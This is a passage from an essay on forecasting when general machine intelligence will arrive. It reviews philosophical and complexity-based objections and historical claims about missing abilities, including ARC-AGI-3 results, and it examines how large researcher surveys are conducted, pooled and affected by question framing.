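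The standard reply is that Gödel proved only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that as well as Lucas can. To conclude that G is true, Lucas needs to know that the system is consistent. He might know this for a few simple axioms, but a system that captured everything he would accept as proof might be too complicated for him to check. It may also be inconsistent, since people often contradict themselves.

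Another reply applies the same reasoning to Lucas himself. He cannot assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" without contradicting himself, but everyone else can see that it is true and can say so. This does not make their minds a higher kind than his.

The physicist Roger Penrose developed a later version, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* gives in steps. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that I am sound, meaning that I prove only truths, so F is sound. Then F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F, is also sound. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, but F′ cannot prove it, even though F′ is supposed to contain everything I know. Penrose concluded that no such F exists.

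Penrose's argument depends on the premise "I know that I am sound". Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If a person were such a system, she could not prove that she was consistent, let alone sound. By assuming that she can, Penrose comes close to assuming his conclusion. She may well be a machine that reasons soundly but can't prove that it does. Gödel accepted that his theorem did not rule out a robot with human mathematical abilities.

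Suppose a forecaster gave the argument a 10% chance of being right, and thought that it would rule out her milestone if it were. She would move a tenth of her probability distribution to "never", which would lower a 50% chance of arrival by some year to 45%. That reduction is probably too large for milestones defined by the ability to do human jobs, because no job requires a person to assert the Gödel sentence of their own brain.

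### How hard was it for evolution?

Natural selection has produced general intelligence at least once, and people usually mention this as encouragement. If a blind process managed it, engineers who know what they want should manage it too. But life took about four billion years to get there. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the argument in 2012, and according to *Evolutionary Argument for Human-Level AI*, they estimated that matching the computing power of the whole process would take more than a century of Moore's law. At one doubling every two years, a century multiplies computing power by about 10¹⁵. (Cotra later used a similar quantity as the highest of her biological anchors.)

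Engineers might need far less, since they can select directly for intelligence and copy ideas from the brain. Shulman and Bostrom were more concerned with a reason engineers might need more. Suppose intelligence evolves either on one suitable planet in a thousand or on one in 10¹⁵. If the universe is large enough, observers exist either way, and all of them find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. Our finding the same on Earth would then favour neither hypothesis. Because of this observer selection effect, evolution may have succeeded here only by extraordinary luck. Some philosophers reject this reasoning and give more weight to hypotheses under which more observers exist. On their view, our existence favours the first hypothesis by a factor of 10¹².

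The time evolution took is also a poor guide. Suppose that a planet stays habitable for six billion years and that intelligence requires two lucky steps in order, one with an average wait of 100 billion years and the other with an average wait of 10 trillion. Both steps happen in time on very few planets. On those planets, each step takes about two billion years on average, and about two billion years are left over. Observers there couldn't tell from the fossil record that one step was a hundred times harder than the other, or that both were very unlikely to happen in time.

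Other animals provide better evidence. Shulman's slides for MIRI cite the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants, whose last common ancestor was something like a flatworm. If evolution produced fairly high intelligence several times from that starting point, those advances can't have depended on a single very unlikely event. Luck could still have mattered earlier, in producing a nervous system that was easy to extend, or later, between a chimpanzee's intelligence and ours. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, describes a late scenario in which natural selection steadily improved the easy parts of the mind while a rough heuristic stood in for the hard part, which then appeared by chance.

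Anyone who believes that building a mind is intractable has to explain how nature produced one. Guerzhoy points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (2026) that physical processes on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If that task is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. He finds it more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP. A simpler explanation is that the task wasn't intractable.

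Evolution therefore sets no firm upper or lower limit on the computation needed for general intelligence. Forecasters who treat the computation evolution used as an upper bound have to assume that Earth was not exceptionally lucky, and those who treat it as a lower bound have to assume that engineers can do no better than natural selection.

### Worst cases and working systems

Most complexity results quoted against AI are about worst cases. A problem counts as intractable if no method solves every instance in a reasonable time, even if nearly all the instances people care about are easy. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Sixty cities allow about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible trips. Yet Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05%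 of the shortest possible length by 2007. Logistics companies routinely use such methods.

People can often change the problem, too. A warehouse robot that navigates badly will do much better if somebody puts barcodes on the floor.

Worst-case results also describe only how fast the number of steps grows as problems get larger, so they don't give the number for a problem of any particular size. A method that takes 2^(*n*/1000) steps is intractable by the usual definition, but at *n* = 10,000 it needs only about a thousand steps. A method that takes *n*¹⁰ steps counts as tractable but would need 10⁴⁰ steps at the same size. Intractability alone therefore doesn't establish van Rooij and colleagues' claim that situations of human-level complexity would require astronomical resources. They would also need to know the size of *n* and how many steps the best method takes at that size.

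These limits apply to people too. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, note that choosing a rational action is intractable in some cases, and they treat human success as a puzzle for cognitive science. People presumably meet easier cases or settle for decisions that are good enough, and a machine could do the same. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, thinks P ≠ NP might plausibly limit brains just as much as computers, so a machine would only need better rules of thumb than ours.

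Complexity could still affect the pace of progress. The writer Ramez Naam argued that each improvement in intelligence may be harder to achieve than the last, so progress would soon slow even if machines designed their successors. Suppose that designers with an intelligence of 1 can build a machine with an intelligence of 2, and that the difficulty of designing a machine grows with the square of its intelligence. The new machine can do twice as much design work as its designers, so it builds one of about 2.8, which builds one of about 3.4, and the series never passes 4. Branwen objects that Naam holds resources fixed. If computing power doubles with each generation, the same calculation shows intelligence growing without limit, and eventually each machine is nearly twice as intelligent as the one before.

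Naam chose the square as an illustration, and no theorem gives the true exponent. To get a date from this kind of argument, someone would have to measure how much extra research and computing power each improvement in AI takes.

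## Which abilities were thought to need ideas that nobody had?

Many pessimists accepted that a machine could in principle match people, but they thought current methods lacked something essential. The remaining work would therefore take what Armstrong and Sotala called insight as well as grind. These critics usually named an ability that machines would lack until someone had the missing idea, so later results can test their claims.

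### What one layer of a network cannot compute

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise patterns. Minsky and Papert (1969) described it in *Perceptrons* as a machine that adds up evidence. It checks many simple features of an image, multiplies each result by a weight, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold.

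The simplest version has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and answers yes when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > θ. Suppose it has to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which means answering yes when exactly one input is 1. The four possible inputs set four conditions:

- 0 and 0 must give no, so θ ≥ 0.
- 1 and 0 must give yes, so *w*₁ > θ.
- 0 and 1 must give yes, so *w*₂ > θ.
- 1 and 1 must give no, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ.

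The two middle conditions require *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training can't find any.

Another layer solves the problem. One inner unit can output 1 if at least one input is 1, and another can output 1 only if both are. The output unit subtracts the second value from the first and outputs 1 if the result is above one half.

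Minsky and Papert proved the much more general result that a perceptron cannot recognize some properties of an image by adding up local evidence. To tell whether an image has an odd number of black points, which is XOR with many inputs, a perceptron needs at least one feature that depends on every point. To tell whether a figure on a 100 × 100 grid is in one piece, it needs features that each depend on many hundreds of points.

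These theorems are correct, but many readers took them to show that neural networks in general were a dead end. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of a university course, says this interpretation led researchers to abandon neural networks almost completely for over a decade. Researchers already knew that networks with more layers could compute XOR, but they lacked a good way to train the inner layers.

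Minsky and Papert encouraged the mistake. Their book mentions an "intuitive judgment" that adding layers was "sterile", and in 1971 they told funding agencies that networks with an inner layer could probably do little more than simple perceptrons. *Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile* (O'Toole, 2026) calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That seems harsh, because in the same passage of their book Minsky and Papert called the matter an important research problem and acknowledged that someone might discover a powerful theorem about training.

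Minsky and Papert also had empirical evidence. They reported that perceptrons did well on very simple problems but rapidly got worse on harder ones, and that making them larger usually didn't help much. In an expanded edition in 1988, they predicted that networks trained in small error-reducing steps, a method called gradient descent, would fail to scale up. That prediction was wrong, since today's language models have billions of weights, are trained by gradient descent, and improve fairly predictably with size. The missing idea was backpropagation, a way to calculate how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. It became widely known in 1986, seventeen years after the book, but networks trained with it didn't clearly beat other methods at recognising photographs until 2012.

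### The combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research. After two months of reading and correspondence, he wrote the *Lighthill Report* (1973), in which he blamed much of the field's disappointing progress on the combinatorial explosion, the very rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as the number of things to combine increases.

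In chess, for example, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking four moves ahead, two by each side, means examining 35⁴ or about 1.5 million positions. Ten moves ahead there are 2.8 × 10¹⁵, which would take a month to examine at a billion positions a second, and twelve moves ahead would take about a century. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only about two moves further.

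Chess programs ignored most moves and scored positions with a formula that people had written. The best programs played about as well as good English club players, and Lighthill thought that whatever intelligence they showed had come from their programmers. He noted that nobody at the time thought learning programs could be applied to chess.

A program that learned its own judgment would answer him, and DeepMind built one, AlphaZero, in 2017. Starting with only the rules, it learned by playing against itself, and it beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions a second. Good judgment lets a program ignore nearly all possible games. If it cuts the moves worth considering from 35 to three, looking ten moves ahead takes 59,049 positions instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁵.

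Lighthill also thought that reading handwriting was "completely out of reach" and that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". By the late 1990s, banks were using a neural network from Yann LeCun's research group to read handwritten cheques, and speech recognition is now a standard feature of phones.

Lighthill was too pessimistic about which problems could be solved, but he was right to doubt that general machine intelligence would arrive in the 20th century. He reported that people who had studied the work generally concluded that broad learning systems with a large store of knowledge were unrealistic in that century. Respected scientists had written to tell him that human-scale general intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed it by 2000.

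### Everything that stays the same

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. They wanted a robot to reason about its actions in formal logic, which meant giving it rules for what each action changes. But the robot also needed rules for what each action leaves unchanged. Without them, it couldn't conclude that a block on the table is still there after someone paints the block. If there were 20 actions and 100 facts, and each action changed two facts, a programmer would need 40 rules for the facts that change and 1,960 for the facts that don't.

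Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in the 1980s that the obvious remedy, telling the robot to assume as few changes as possible, isn't enough. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a turkey called Fred. We expect Fred to die. But the robot could equally suppose that the gun became unloaded during the wait and Fred survived, because that story contains no more changes than the one in which he dies.

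Logicians had good solutions by the 1990s. One solution gives each fact a single rule: the fact is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action didn't make it false. The robot then needs about 100 rules instead of 2,000.

Philosophers were more interested in how a mind picks out the few relevant facts among everything it knows. McCarthy's example of crossing a river by boat shows the difficulty. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other, and anyone can think of further conditions that no programmer listed.

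Testing a machine for this means putting it in a changing situation for which nobody has written the rules. One such test is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, a 2026 language model, kept track of what was happening in the games. Its notes for one game recorded the turn, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. When it could run code, it wrote a program to model some moving patrols and another to compare its predictions with what happened. So machines can handle the problem in small worlds with fixed rules. The games don't test harder versions of it, such as a river crossing, where almost anything could turn out to matter.

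### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that trying to program intelligence as explicit rules was a mistake. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules, even unconsciously. A learner driver may change gear at a particular speed because an instructor told her to, but an experienced driver responds to the situation and often can't explain how, so programmers have no stated rules to copy. Dreyfus also thought that much of this skill came from having a body and growing up among other people.

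Chess was a poor test of Dreyfus's argument, although AI researchers enjoyed pointing out that a program had beaten him at it in 1967. A computer can make up for a lack of insight in chess by searching. Better tests are recognising a face or telling whether a sentence sounds natural, which people do easily but can't fully explain. Machines now do both, after learning from examples instead of rules. Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules wouldn't be enough, but this turned out not to be a limit on computers. He later accepted that neural networks avoided his original objection, but still doubted that they would generalise as people do without something like a human body and human needs.

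Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His explanation was that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving but very little time to improve abstract reasoning, which feels hard to us because we are bad at it. Lighthill had reported the same surprise in the 1970s, when engineers found it formidably difficult to give a robot even the hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn.

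Machines have since caught up on much of the perception. They identify objects in photographs very well, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. But the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, convened a panel of 24 experienced researchers, which reported that nobody could yet build a physical agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks (AAAI, 2025). The panel pointed out that text leaves out the everyday knowledge that writers expect readers to have, and that watching a video doesn't teach an agent how to act, but it saw no intrinsic obstacle to building such an agent.

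A robot that could move around and handle objects in an unfamiliar house as well as a small child would meet Moravec's challenge. Progress on screen-based tests is weak evidence of how close such a robot is. Forecasters who date HLMI or FAOL have to account for this challenge, but those who date the Automated Coder or LEAP's version of AGI can mostly ignore it.

### Learning from few examples, and learning causes

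By the 2010s neural networks could learn many tasks but needed a great deal of data. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and three colleagues proposed the challenges of recognising a new handwritten character after seeing it once and learning the Atari game Frostbite as quickly as a person. A DeepMind program had practised each of its games for about 924 hours, while a human tester had practised for two, yet the program scored less than a tenth as much as he did on Frostbite. Lake and his colleagues thought machines needed some basic understanding of objects and other agents, and the ability to build causal models.

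In 2021 a program called EfficientZero averaged well above the human score on 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, although it still did badly on Frostbite. The objection that machines need far more data than people is harder to answer for large language models, which learn from trillions of words, at least ten thousand times as many as a child hears before adulthood. This comparison may not be fair, because a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a network starts with random weights.

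Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation, had a different complaint. He described deep learning in 2018 as "just curve fitting", because it finds what tends to occur together and not what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose doctors treat 100 severe and 100 mild cases of a disease, and give a drug to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones:

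| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All cases | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

If severity is the only reason the groups differ, giving the drug to everyone would lead to 70% recovering, the average of 50% and 90%, and giving it to nobody would lead to 60%, so the drug helps even though the last row makes it look harmful. In Pearl's notation, *P*(recovery | drug) is 58% but *P*(recovery | do(drug)) is 70%. No amount of data like the last row could reveal this. The learner needs to know, or assume, that severity affects both treatment and recovery.

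Pearl proposed to test machines by telling them a simple causal story and asking what would happen if someone acted differently. Language models can now answer many such questions. Pearl attributes this to their learning from text by people who already had causal models, so the machines may be repeating human knowledge instead of working out causes from data. A test that excludes this possibility needs a system that nobody has written about, in which the machine can find the causes only by acting.

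### Chollet's tests

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, had set out to build tests of roughly that kind. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. He argued that skill at a task isn't intelligence, since a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill with enough training data. If one chess player reaches a certain standard after a hundred games and another needs a million, they are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently.

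Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) gives the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People can solve most of these puzzles, but early language models solved almost none. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. Chollet and his colleagues released harder puzzles in 2025 and the games of ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.

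In those games the player must find out what the controls do, how the environment works and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. Human testers could solve all the games, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. After studying 160 of their attempts, ARC Prize reported a common failure in which the AI correctly noticed an action's local effect but misunderstood how the whole game worked.

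This changed within months. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a July system that scored 100% on the public games by building and testing a runnable model of each one. Developers can study the public games in advance, so ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra on non-public games are stronger evidence. Astra scored 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning between moves, and at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote.

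At its highest reasoning setting, with its reasoning preserved, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Chollet's test directly answers Lake's concern about learning quickly, and partly answers Pearl's, because Astra had to discover by experiment how each game worked. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, and acknowledges that it didn't.

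The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize didn't select for skill at puzzles, so the median is far from expert level. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, which would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts at ARC Prize's rate of roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. The cost doesn't count against Astra under Chollet's definition, which concerns experience, but it could matter for milestones that limit cost, such as HLMI.

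### World models

Yann LeCun, whose group built the cheque reader, became the best-known critic of relying on language models. Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, believed scaling alone would not lead to human-level AI. He thinks the missing ingredient is a world model, which predicts how a situation will change after each possible action, so that a machine can compare plans before trying them. The predictions should leave out irrelevant detail, just as a driver has to predict where the next car will be but not how every leaf beside the road will move.

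LeCun often mentions that a teenager can learn to drive with about twenty hours of practice. A machine that learned a new physical skill that quickly, mainly by watching the world, would be good evidence for his approach. If the machine were a scaled-up language model, it would be evidence against his criticism of such models.

The ARC results rule out the strong claim that systems built on language models can't form world models, since Tycho and Astra formed them for games they had never seen. Astra's ARC Prize notes described objects and mechanisms in a compact algebraic shorthand that it invented as it went along. But the games have fixed rules and no chance events, while LeCun is mostly concerned with the physical world. He can also reply that recent models involve more than scaling, because developers now train them by trial and error on difficult problems and let them run code. That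 is true, but it makes his claim difficult to refute, since he could credit any success to whatever developers had added.

### What the AAAI survey asked

Many others in the field shared LeCun's doubt that scaling would be enough. For its report, AAAI surveyed 475 people in the AI research community, and 76% of respondents called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Newspapers and forecasters widely quoted the figure as evidence that AGI was far off.

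About two-thirds of those surveyed worked or studied mainly at universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025) gives a share of 36% for its own topic. If the AGI questions drew a similar response, the 76% is based on answers from about 150 to 260 people, who may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

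The wording leaves much unspecified. "Current AI approaches" could mean larger language models alone, or everything laboratories were doing by early 2025, including training models to reason at length. "Unlikely" might mean a 5% chance to one respondent and 30% to another. Most importantly, the question didn't ask for a date or how long finding the missing ideas would take. Someone who expected those ideas within three years could give the same answer as someone who expected them in a century.

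The researchers did suggest what might be missing. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit symbols and rules. Astra's notation and programs complicate that forecast, because symbols clearly helped but a neural network produced them without anyone having to build them in.

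The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists other gaps that the AAAI report identified, including long-term planning, memory for past events and continual learning. Astra planned well enough to finish the games. It scored much higher when software preserved its reasoning, which suggests that memory was still a weakness, but one that engineers could partly fix outside the model.

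Continual learning is harder. A new employee gets better over months as she learns how her colleagues work and which mistakes to avoid. A language model can take notes and read them later, but its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so its experience on the job doesn't become lasting skill in the same way. Good notes might be enough. A suitable test would compare the model's improvement with a person's over months, which a game that takes a few minutes can't do.

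### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

People who expect general machine intelligence to arrive early see a pattern in which a critic names something machines can't do, a machine does it, and the critic decides it never required intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed this up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess, handwriting and ordinary conversation all seemed to require a mind before computers managed them.

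The critics reply that a test was only a proxy, a convenient task that they expected to be difficult without general ability. Deep Blue showed that chess was a poor proxy. ARC Prize also warned, when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a perfect score wouldn't prove that AGI had arrived. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and the benchmark's small games with fixed goals test little of that.

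A critic who gave a warning in advance has a good defence against the charge of moving the goalposts, but she should still take the result into account. Suppose she is 80% sure that current methods lack an essential ingredient. She thinks a machine has a 25% chance of passing her test this year if she is right, and a 75% chance if she is wrong. If the machine passes, her confidence should fall to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.15), or about 57%. She can reasonably remain sceptical, but she should expect general machine intelligence sooner than she did before.

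Open-ended judgment, such as deciding which research question deserves ten years of work, is now among the most important abilities in dispute. It is hard to test because there is no answer key, and experts may disagree for years about whether a choice was good. ARC Prize is still working out how to evaluate open-ended innovation. Neither side can point to a result that the other has to accept until critics agree on a test and say beforehand what a pass would mean.

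## What do large surveys of researchers say, and how have the answers moved?

Researchers can estimate when general machine intelligence will arrive without agreeing on which abilities machines still lack. Since 2012, several teams have asked large numbers of them for such estimates. One team has surveyed the field four times with nearly the same questions, so its results also show how opinion has changed.

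Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. Some had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, others belonged to a Greek AI association, and 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in the field. The survey used HLMI in its weaker sense, meaning a machine that can match a typical person in most professions. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

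AI Impacts runs a repeated survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), of people who have published at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the 2024 round, which did not appear until 2026, and sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives that round's median date for a narrower milestone, solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

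The Forecasting Research Institute ran the other two projects. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* uses some of their answers in a model to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The institute's LEAP panel has answered questions in waves since the summer of 2025.

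| Survey | When | Respondents | Milestone | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 170 | HLMI, weaker sense | 2040–2050 |
| ESPAI | 2016 | 352 | HLMI | 2061 |
| ESPAI | 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2060 |
| XPT | 2022 | 169 | Transformative AI, calculated with a model | 2052 (experts), 2065 (superforecasters) |
| ESPAI | October 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 |
| ESPAI | October 2023 | 2,778 | FAOL | 2116 |
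| ESPAI | December 2024 | 1,580 | A famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 |
| LEAP, wave 8 | April–May 2026 | at least 264 | AGI, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

Only the three HLMI rows from ESPAI compare like with like. The mathematics row shows that opinion doesn't move in step on every question. In 2023 the combined forecast for the same kind of problem was 27 years, or about 2050, so on this point the 2024 respondents were no more optimistic, even though their answers as a whole pointed to earlier dates. (AI solved such a problem in September 2026.)

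The XPT dates need even more care because nobody in the tournament gave them as answers. They come from a model by Epoch AI, a research group, which dates transformative AI from trends in computing. The model gives 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and 2036 with Epoch's own. Much of the difference comes from how fast each group expected spending on the largest training runs to grow. The superforecasters' range was about 6% to 11% a year, and Epoch's was 34% to 91%. Over ten years, spending would grow less than threefold at 11% a year and nearly nineteenfold at 34%. The 2065 date therefore mostly reflects expectations about spending, and a superforecaster who was wrong about that might have had quite ordinary views about AI.

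### From three answers to a curve

An ESPAI respondent supplies only three points. Suppose that in 2023 she gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These happen to be the median answers that Adamczewski reports for people who had to fill in the years. To combine her view with everyone else's, AI Impacts needs her probability for all the other years too, so it fits a gamma distribution to her answers. This is a flexible curve that starts at zero and levels off at 100%. Her probability of arrival within *t* years becomes

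F(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) × ∫ *u*^(*k*−1) e^(−*u*) d*u*, with *u* running from 0 to *t*/θ

Here *k* sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over more or fewer years, and Γ(*k*) is the constant that makes it level off at 100%. AI Impacts chooses the *k* and θ that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and her three points. With *k* = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years, the curve gives 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50, very close to her answers. It also gives 24% by 2033, a year the survey didn't ask her about.

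A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers but each respondent gives three points, so the curve generally can't pass through all of them. It then tends to match two and miss the third badly. One respondent in Adamczewski's examples thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. That cuts the chance of the milestone taking longer than 150 years from one in ten to one in 5,000. The method counts this as a small error because the two percentages are only ten points apart.

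Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass through every point and found that the combined forecast hardly changed, so the gamma's inexact fit is fairly harmless.

### How to combine people who disagree

Pooling matters much more. Take the respondent above and add two invented colleagues who expect HLMI later:

| HLMI within | First | Second | Third | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
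| 20 years | 50% | 10% | 2% | 21% | 10% |
| 100 years | 99% | 80% | 20% | 66% | 80% |

The average is higher than the median at 20 years because one person expects early arrival, and lower at 100 years because one person is still doubtful. The averaged curve therefore starts rising sooner and takes much longer to finish. Adamczewski found this pattern for both general milestones and all four occupations he examined.

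Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work. Among respondents who gave years for FAOL, the median wait for a 50% chance was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people entered enormous numbers.

Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric result falls to 1.0%. The geometric method breaks down on the ESPAI data, though, because in nearly every year some fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and a single such curve pulls the whole result toward that extreme.

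Grace and colleagues average the probabilities and keep the two milestones apart. Adamczewski takes medians and combines the milestones into one forecast, on the grounds that both questions are about machines outperforming people at everything. The same answers from 2023 then produce these dates:

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
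| FAOL, averaged | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's rerun of the original method puts FAOL at 2110 instead of the published 2116. The middle date moves 26 years, from the familiar 2047 to 2073, without anyone changing their mind. It would be wrong to treat 2073 as the corrected figure, because he is only moderately confident that the questions belong together and has very low confidence that the median is better than the average. But he also found that people quote the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, so most readers have seen only the earlier one.

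### Two wordings, two dates

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was more than sixty years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts asks different people the two questions, so no respondent has to reconcile the two dates. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

FAOL respondents may have been thinking of adoption or of disruption to science, as discussed earlier, but the order of the questions could also be responsible. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Jobs in computing and mathematics were the most common suggestion, with 91 responses, followed by jobs in science. Many respondents had therefore just been thinking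 about work like their own, whose difficulties they knew in detail.

Another pair of answers fits this explanation. Among people asked for the probability of HLMI within ten years, the median answer was 10%. But the median probability that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Machines can't be more likely to do every task than to do the tasks of one profession. People seem to give lower probabilities when they picture a particular job, and it isn't obvious which answer deserves more trust. Thinking about details can reveal obstacles, or it can make people forget there may be ways around them.

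A second framing effect comes from whether the survey asks for years or probabilities. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for years. They gave the other half fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for probabilities. The people who filled in years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, and those who filled in probabilities put it 34 years away, although a consistent person would describe the same curve either way. The published figure gives both groups equal weight.

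The effect is just as clear for retail salespeople. Respondents given the year 2043 gave a median probability of 50% that machines could do the job by then. When others were asked for the year in which the probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier, so the first group's median answer would be among the later ones in the second group.

One plausible cause is that people take hints from the numbers in the question. Seeing 40 or 50 years on a form may make such waits seem reasonable, while people given a blank box for "50%" may write the first round number that comes to mind. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, but the difference matters for comparisons over time. Müller and Bostrom also gave people probabilities and asked for years, so their median of 2040 across all respondents should be compared with the 17-year answer from 2023, which also gives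 2040. On that comparison, the date didn't change in a decade, although the later respondents were dating a much harder milestone.

The form of the question also obscures how much researchers disagree. Of 671 researchers who compared their views on HLMI with a typical researcher's, 44% thought they differed "not much" and only 10% "a lot". Yet among those who gave a number of years, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50 years. Many researchers evidently misjudged their colleagues' views or considered a gap of several decades moderate. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

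### The people who did not answer

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, and roughly 14% answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, told Scientific American that he had read the questions and declined because many of them were written from the perspective of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

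Because 86% of those invited didn't answer, even a modest difference between their views and the respondents' would change the result. Suppose respondents give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on average, and the others would have given 30%. The average for everyone invited would be 0.14 × 50% + 0.86 × 30%, or about 33%, and the median year would be decades later. No statistical test on the completed forms can rule this out.

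The bias could make the dates too early or too late. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may overrepresent optimists about AI, which would make the dates too early. But staff at the leading companies are busy and often can't discuss unreleased work. If they were less likely to reply, the survey missed some of the people with the shortest timelines.

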